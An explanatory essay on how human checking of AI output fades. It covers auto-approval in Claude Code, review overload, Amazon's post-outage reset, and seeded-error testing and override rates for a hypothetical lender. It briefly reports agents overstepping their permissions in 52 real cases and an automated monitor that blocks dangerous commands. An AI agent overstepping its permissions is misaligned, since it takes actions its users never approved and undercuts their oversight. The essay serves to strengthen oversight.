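Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before most of these actions unless the user had chosen otherwise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also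 interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval as a change of method rather than fading care. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this interpretation, because people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often.

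However, people who no longer approve each step can object only by interrupting, so they would probably interrupt more often even if they had become less careful overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 32% of cases, people stepped in to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users may also have trusted the tool more from the start, since people who didn't like it would have left long before their 750th session.

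Approval rates are even harder to interpret, because even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

The later article also describes an experiment on whether people notice a bad request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. The testers who reached 50 requests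 may have been the ones who clicked fastest, but habit or fatigue seems a likely cause of at least part of the drop.

Yet Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of single requests. They seem to stay more attentive when making an occasional substantial decision than when making a long series of small ones. So both interpretations of the February figures are probably partly right. The drop in attention is another reason for the lender to leave routine comparisons to software.

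People also create permanent exceptions to escape the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched the permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. Users can also write their own rules to let certain commands through, which takes a few seconds, and these rules don't expire. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written one, and many of the rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

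### More work for the same reviewers

Checking also fades because AI can produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Within ten months, the average developer was submitting about twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes). The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

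The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI review coverage rose from about 19% to 84%, filling much of the gap. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

These reviewers did more careful reviewing in total as the number of pull requests grew, so it would be unfair to call them lazy. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. The number that received a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

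Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and follow-up fixes soon after AI-written changes did not rise either. This is evidence that the company didn't suffer a sudden drop in quality, and perhaps much of the lost review had been finding few problems. But as He and colleagues point out, these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may not know for years whether the lost review was valuable.

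*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same pattern in code from 224 organisations. People kept reviewing about 80% of the changes made without AI, but by June 2026 they wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines on those changes as in early 2024. For changes made with AI, the comment rate fell to 36% of its early 2024 level. These rates could also have fallen because the code became wordier. A manager who tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have seen almost no decline for changes made without AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that 77.8% of 239 survey respondents had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

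The lender's weekly checks take 23 hours, at six minutes per loan. Suppose the AI tool helps the team process twice as many loans, but the lender still allows only 23 hours for checking. Checkers can now spend three minutes on each loan, or six minutes on half of them. If a three-minute check catches more than 30% of serious errors, checking every loan for three minutes will find more of those errors than checking half the loans for six.

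But the hurried checks hide the shortage because every loan still gets a completed form, whereas the records would at least show unchecked loans. The lender should pay for the extra 23 hours, because a careful check on a large loan is worth far more than it costs, even when the number of loans doubles. If the lender can't find the people, it can decide in advance which work may go ahead without a human check, as He and colleagues advise.

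### Amazon's 90-day reset

Organisations often bring checks back after something goes wrong. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says one on 2 March reportedly lost Amazon 120,000 orders and another on 5 March lost it 6.3 million. Amazon then reportedly introduced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of its most important systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it, according to NDTV.

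The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon called the claim of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It also said that none of the outages involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

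*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes another Financial Times claim, that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents until someone deleted the reference before a meeting. The public evidence doesn't establish how large a part AI played. But Amazon's account of the wiki incident describes someone acting on an AI tool's advice without finding out that it was wrong, and a review that looked only for AI-written code would have missed that.

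It is also unclear whether the two reviews were new or an existing requirement that engineers had been bypassing. Canadian Occupational Safety calls the approvals additional, which suggests that at least some were new. But Amazon reportedly also told engineers to follow its central engineering rules, which may well have existed before the outages.

For anyone copying the idea, adding a check may be enough if none existed before. But if people were already skipping the check, they will probably start skipping it again once memories of the outages fade, unless the company finds out why they skipped it. A 90-day limit gives somebody a deadline for deciding what happens next, but if nobody decides, the extra care can lapse on day 91.

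### Keeping the rule alive

The rule needs an owner, a named person who answers for whether people still follow it. At Minot, the Defense Science Board found significant confusion about who could authorise the movement of weapons and recommended returning that authority to the wing commander. The lender could choose someone from its risk team whose bonus doesn't depend on how many loans go out. Only the owner or a named deputy should be able to grant an exception.

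Some exceptions are unavoidable, because accounts arrive late and checkers fall ill. The lender should log each one with the reason, the name of the person who allowed it, and its end date. An entry might read, "Loan 4417 checked without the notes to the accounts, which the borrower's accountant will send by Friday." Writing an entry should take less than a minute, and nobody should get into trouble for it, because otherwise people will skip the notes without logging the exception.

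To avoid repeated waivers like NASA's, the lender could limit how often the owner may grant an exception for the same reason. After the third in a quarter, the owner would have to fix the cause or propose changing the rule. Suppose the log shows 90 exceptions in 2,990 checks over three months, 60 of them because accounts arrived late. The lender then has a problem with how it collects documents, and telling its checkers to be more careful won't help. An empty log after a busy quarter would be more worrying, because exceptions may have gone unrecorded.

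The rule should also have a regular review, perhaps every six months. At each review, somebody from another team watches a checker do a few checks and compares them with the written rule. Some of the differences will be improvements. For instance, checkers may now start with the borrower's bank statements because these are harder to manipulate than accounts, and the lender should then rewrite the rule to match. If the difference is a shortcut, the owner should ask why people take it before telling them to stop, since they often won't have time to do the full check.

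Rotating checkers can help because newcomers haven't picked up the local habits. A crew from another base found the warheads by doing the check that Minot's crews had skipped. Banks use compulsory leave for a similar purpose. The lender could exchange a checker with another office for one week each quarter, and ask the visitor to follow the written rule literally and note anything that surprises the regular staff. None of these cases tested rotation, though. A visitor also knows less about local borrowers, and won't notice a shortcut that is normal in their own office too.

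### Telling a justified relaxation from drift

A lender that never relaxes a check will eventually waste a lot of money on checks that find nothing. It should therefore let people relax a check, but only through a recorded decision based on evidence about what that check catches.

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to use an automated system by default on several plans, instead of asking users to approve each action, and published its evidence. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. If the system blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

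The evidence has limits. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people can leave it running for longer. It compared the automated system with typical users, and a careful reviewer might catch far more than 13.6%. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the system missed 17%, and Anthropic wrote that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. But Anthropic did measure whether the automated system did the job of the check it replaced, whereas Uber's explanation for removing the second operator covered only the job of recording, not the job of watching.

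An organisation that tries to do the same can easily misread its own records. Suppose the lender's checkers examine 2,600 large loans over three months and find 8 serious errors, when they would normally find about 31. The tool may have improved, or the checkers may have stopped looking properly. The lender is starting to offer loans that could lose £3,000 each, and has to decide whether to check them.

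| | The tool has improved | The checking has faded |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are seriously wrong | 0.5% | 2% |
| Share of those that checkers catch | 60% | 15% |
| Errors found in 2,600 checks | 8 | 8 |
| Value of a check on a £3,000 loan, as people do it now | £9 | £9 |
| Value of a careful check on the same loan | £9 | £36 |
| What the lender should do | Drop the check | Get people to check properly |

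In both cases, a £15 check looks like a waste of money because it saves only £9 on average. That is correct if the tool has improved. But if the checking has faded, the lender would be stopping checks because they had been done poorly, and would lose an average of £60 per loan (2% of £3,000) instead of spending £15 on a check. People who are tired of checking will favour the explanation that the tool has improved, and they may sincerely believe it.

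So a record of few errors should never be enough to relax a check. The lender also has to measure how many errors its checkers would catch if the errors were there. If they still catch about 60%, the tool has probably improved, and the lender could write a decision like this:

> We will now check every loan above £5,000, instead of every loan above £1,250. In the past three months, checkers found 8 serious errors in 2,600 loans, and a separate test showed that they still catch about 60% of serious errors. Software will keep picking one in ten of the smaller loans for a check. The head of risk approved this change, which ends after six months unless she renews it. It ends immediately if the supplier updates the tool or if checkers find five serious errors in loans between £1,250 and £5,000.

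The £5,000 comes from the same formula, £15 / (0.005 × 0.6). The limit of five errors guards against the possibility that the tool is worse at smaller loans, since all the evidence came from large ones. Suppose the lender makes 200 of the new £3,000 loans a week. Over six months, software would pick 520 of them for checking. Checkers would find one or two serious errors if 0.5% of the recommendations were wrong, but about six if the rate were still 2%.

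## Testing whether the checks still work

Before the lender relaxes a check, it needs to know what share of serious errors its checkers catch. It can't learn this from its records, because nobody writes down an error that everyone missed. Re-examining approved loans is a slow way to find out. If checkers catch 60% of serious errors, only about 0.8% of approved loans are seriously wrong. A careful person who re-examined 500 of them, at a cost of £7,500, would find two or three.

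### What completed forms leave out

A completed form doesn't prove that anyone checked the output. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but provide little of it.

Asking people how much they check doesn't show whether the checks work either. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* verified an average of 70% of what AI tools drafted for them. They may have sensibly concentrated on the riskiest passages or grown complacent, and we can't tell which from the survey. Speed and confidence can also be misleading measures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking AI agents' work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

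The lender needs several measures, because each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | Where the lender can get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Objections that turned out to be right | Falls when the tool improves |
| Errors missed | Planted errors that got through | Planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| False alarms | Objections that turned out to be wrong | Falls when nobody dares to object |
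| Time per check | The software's records | An open file doesn't prove attention |
| Whether people feel able to check anyone's work | The earlier survey, and planted errors under senior and junior names | People overstate their willingness |

Catches and false alarms belong together, since a checker who declined every loan would catch every error.

Counting errors may also encourage people to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

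### False threats in airport X-rays

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that an organisation places among real outputs to measure how many errors its checkers catch. The organisation removes it before the outputs are used. Airports have the longest experience with a similar method. Real bombs are very rare in baggage, so many airports use *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners report the added image, the system shows a message that the threat was false. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

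*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied one European airport where screeners found 88% of the false threats. Fifty-one screeners then rated 600 of the images. About 34% of the airport's images had a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of images of bags.

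Screeners may have found some of these threats because they looked fake or were badly hidden. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners in undercover tests in the United States. Those tests covered whole checkpoints in another country, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is too large to assume that a score on planted errors equals the catch rate for real ones.

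### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which that share was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell a target from other objects, but it made them much more inclined to answer "nothing there". Most of the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, close to the lender's 2%. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. Reading accounts is also different from searching a picture.

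Even so, seeded errors have to be rare too. If the lender tested its checkers on a special batch of files in which half contained errors, the checkers would expect errors and be readier to report them.

Planted targets can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%. The gain was clear for the letter planted most often (70.5% to 78.9%), but could have been chance for the letter planted less often (66.9% to 69.9%). A checker who keeps meeting planted insurance payouts may therefore get better at spotting payouts without getting better at spotting hidden debts.

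The lender probably can't count on seeded errors to improve its checks much. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, planted targets tripled the total number of targets. The lender's 230 weekly checks already contain about 4.6 serious errors, and if it adds four seeded ones, fewer than 4% of the files will contain a serious or seeded error. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. The lender should use seeding mainly to measure how well its checks work.

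### Seeding an error, step by step

The lender's list of its tool's real failures is the best source of realistic mistakes to plant. Some of the planted mistakes should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Making good errors required deleting text as well as adding false statements. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) adds two useful practices: grading each error as subtle, clear or blatant, and including unaltered copies to count false alarms.

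An AI model can draft the errors, but a person should edit them. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters judged 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into papers and found that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences. A second person should then confirm that each error is serious. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw the original and altered versions side by side and chose the sounder one before learning what had changed.

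Suppose the tool correctly warns that an applicant owes a director £40,000, due in March, and recommends declining the loan. The owner of the checking rule copies this output, deletes the warning and changes the recommendation to "approve". One checker receives the altered copy with the applicant's real accounts, while another handles the original. The test is fair because the debt is still in the accounts, and it doesn't delay the applicant because the original is checked at the same time.

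The altered copy then has to reach the checker in the usual way. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, found this hard when it began slipping fake cases into its analysts' work in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 as tests. Some had paperwork that was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. Analysts recognised another because the fingerprints on a crowbar weren't where someone would normally hold it.

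Houston aimed for test cases equal to 5% of its casework. At the lender, that would mean 11 or 12 a week, more than twice the number of real serious errors in the same checks. Four a week seems better. Software should assign the test cases at random. The colleague whose name appears as the sender must agree beforehand, as Houston's police officers did.

Removing the error is the step that can do real harm if it fails. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who said he had removed invented legal authorities from an AI draft, but the uncorrected version reached the court. The lender's software should therefore block the release of money on an altered copy, whatever the checker answers. The owner should also keep a list of tests and confirm each day that every finished one has left the system.

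Some work is too dangerous for tests that seed mistakes in AI advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose such tests in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, but would never run them in live nuclear command. They would let some doctors suspend the tests when the risk seems too high.

Checkers should get private feedback the same day, with the page containing the evidence. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss, because a planted target can't change what people expect if they never learn it was there. But the lender shouldn't send a "well done" after every sound loan. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every search was associated with a stronger tendency to answer "nothing there", probably because it keeps confirming that targets are rare.

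A miss may also be the fault of the test or the procedure. One Houston analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and was right, because the quality staff had contaminated it. In another test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the laboratory added a third person to look for it.

### Tests on AI output

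Most published tests of people checking AI output, such as Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, are experiments rather than routine workplace programmes. *Bias in the Loop* may be the closest to office work. In it, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers varied whether the first three tables were all correct or all contained errors, to see whether early impressions of the AI affected later checks.

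Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it rather than a person. The lender could use the same method to test whether checkers catch fewer errors in a senior person's work. With the director's permission, it could put similar seeded errors under the director's name and a junior colleague's. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%, it would need about 200 seeded errors, which would take nearly a year at four a week.

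In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that banks run such tests themselves by occasionally seeding AI output with errors and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Coney also suggests comparing reviewers' confidence with their accuracy. The lender's form already records how sure each checker is, so the lender could measure how often people who were "80% sure" had missed a seeded error.

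### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose checkers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%. Another 50 would probably give a slightly different result, so the lender should report a range. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share caught and *n* the number of seeded errors. Here it gives 0.80 ± 0.11, or 69% to 91%. An exact calculation, which is better for small samples, gives about 66% to 90%. So a score of 80% could come from a team that misses one error in three or from one that misses one in ten.

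A small sample is enough to detect a collapse in checking. The lender wants to know whether its checkers still catch 60% of errors or now catch only 15%. With 20 seeded errors, a team that catches 60% has about a 2% chance of catching seven or fewer, and a team that catches 15% has less than a 1% chance of catching eight or more. At four seeded errors a week, the lender could therefore distinguish these two rates in five weeks. Reliably detecting a drop from 60% to 50% would take about 390 seeded errors before the change and 390 after it, or nearly two years for each set.

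Some checks should almost never miss an error, such as comparing the account number on a payment with the one on the contract. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching 60 errors in a row would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A team that catches all 60 can therefore say with about 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. If it misses one, it needs about 93 tests in total to say the same.

The Houston laboratory faced the same limits. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that after 189 toxicology tests, its director could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 3% for samples containing alcohol or drugs. The upper limit for clean samples was higher, at 9%, because far fewer of the tests used clean samples.

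These ranges allow for chance, but not for the possibility that seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones. If checkers catch 80% of 50 obvious seeded errors, seeding 500 more like them will narrow the range, but the score will still overstate how many real errors they catch.

Seeding errors costs little compared with the losses it can reveal. If each seeded error costs £60 to prepare (an hour at £1 a minute) and £15 to check, four a week cost £300. If the catch rate on the 200 largest loans fell from 60% to 15%, it would cost the lender £36,000 a week (200 × 0.02 × 0.45 × £20,000).

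### When a test feels like a trap

Secret tests could bring back the suspicion that the checking rule was meant to remove. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious because someone could trick them at any moment. Staff may also start rejecting good advice or switch to unmonitored AI tools.

Announcing each test would avoid the deception but make the results less useful. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples they didn't know were tests. As a compromise, Houston announced the programme but not the individual tests. Managers explained its purpose in advance and promised to treat any mistake like an ordinary quality problem. The quality staff also ran a blind taste test of chocolate chip cookies to ease people's fears.

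The director also made a standing bet with the analysts. Anyone who correctly identified a test won a $10 coffee card, while a wrong guess cost a dollar. The analysts enjoyed this, and their explanations helped the quality staff make better tests. But Hundl and colleagues say the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. A lender wouldn't want its checkers to spend their time looking for fakes instead of errors.

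Checkers should see their own results, because people may ease off if only a team result counts, as they did in Cymek's experiment. But a manager who ranks checkers by those results will mostly be ranking them by luck. Suppose five equally good checkers each receive ten seeded errors a quarter and catch 60% on average. In a given quarter, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of them catches three or fewer, and about a 21% chance that at least one catches nine or more. The manager might send the first for retraining and praise the second.

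The lender could give each person their results privately, publish only the team's total, and let the manager see an individual's score after 50 seeded errors. If someone has caught only 20 of the 50, the 95% interval for their catch rate is about 26% to 55%, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the low score. The manager should first ask whether that person had enough time and could open the documents. The drawback is that reaching 50 seeded errors takes 15 months at ten a quarter. An airport can justify acting sooner because its screeners see many more tests and a missed bomb could kill people.

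Seeding can also make ordinary checks less awkward. If checkers catch planted and real errors equally often, nearly half of the serious errors they find will be planted (4 out of 8.6). A checker who finds one in a colleague's recommendation has much less reason to think the colleague was careless, and can raise it without seeming to accuse anyone. For this to work, checkers must treat every error as real until the owner tells them it was planted, and the owner must always tell them when it was.

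### Reading override rates

An *override rate* is the share of AI recommendations that people reject. It depends on three things that the lender can't see in the rate itself:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are seriously wrong, *c* is the share of those that checkers catch, and *f* is the share of sound recommendations that checkers reject by mistake.

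| Situation | Seriously wrong (*e*) | Caught (*c*) | Sound ones rejected (*f*) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checkers | 2% | 60% | 1% | 2.2% |
| Checkers who skim but object more often | 2% | 15% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Better tool, careful checkers | 0.5% | 60% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Same tool, checkers who defer to it | 2% | 15% | 1% | 1.3% |

A rate of 1.3% could therefore mean that the tool has improved or that people have stopped questioning it. Seeded errors give an estimate of *c*, and false alarms in ordinary work give an estimate of *f*, so the lender can work out roughly how often the tool is wrong.

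A target for the override rate would make decisions worse. Suppose a manager wants checkers to reject 5% of the 200 largest loans each week, to prove they are thinking independently. That means ten rejections, but only four of the recommendations are seriously wrong, so even perfect checkers would have to turn away six sound loans. Almog's freelancers had no target and still rejected good advice when they thought relying on AI would count against them. A 1% ceiling would be just as bad, because checkers could reject only two loans and would have to let at least two seriously wrong ones through.

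### Introducing the rule one group at a time

Houston added its laboratory sections to the testing programme gradually between 2015 and 2018, so that later sections could learn from earlier problems. An organisation with several teams can introduce a checking rule in the same way, and if it chooses the order of the teams at random, it can find out whether the rule works.

Suppose the lender has six lending teams. All six start receiving seeded errors and answering the short survey two months before any team adopts the rule.

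| Teams | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Old practice | New rule | New rule | New rule |
| C and D | Old practice | Old practice | New rule | New rule |
| E and F | Old practice | Old practice | Old practice | New rule |

If every team switched in month 3 and the supplier updated the tool that month, nobody could tell which change had affected the results. With a staggered start, the lender can compare teams with and without the rule in the same month. Suppose teams A and B go from catching 40% of seeded errors to 60%, while the other four go from 40% to 45% without the rule. The best estimate of the rule's effect is then 15 percentage points.

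The lender should measure social cost at the same time, by repeating the survey questions about requests for evidence and again comparing how often people check senior and junior colleagues' recommendations. If the catch rate rises but people still take requests as criticism, the rule is working but the lender should improve how it explains the checks. If people become relaxed about being checked but the catch rate stays at 40%, they may be doing the checks without looking closely for errors.

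With 20 seeded errors per team in each two-month period, 480 in all, the estimate of the rule's effect on the share of errors caught would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The trial could confirm a large improvement but could easily miss a modest one. Even that margin is optimistic, because there are only six teams and each may change for reasons unrelated to the rule. Teams also talk to one another, and if E and F start checking more carefully before the rule applies to them, it will look less effective than it is.
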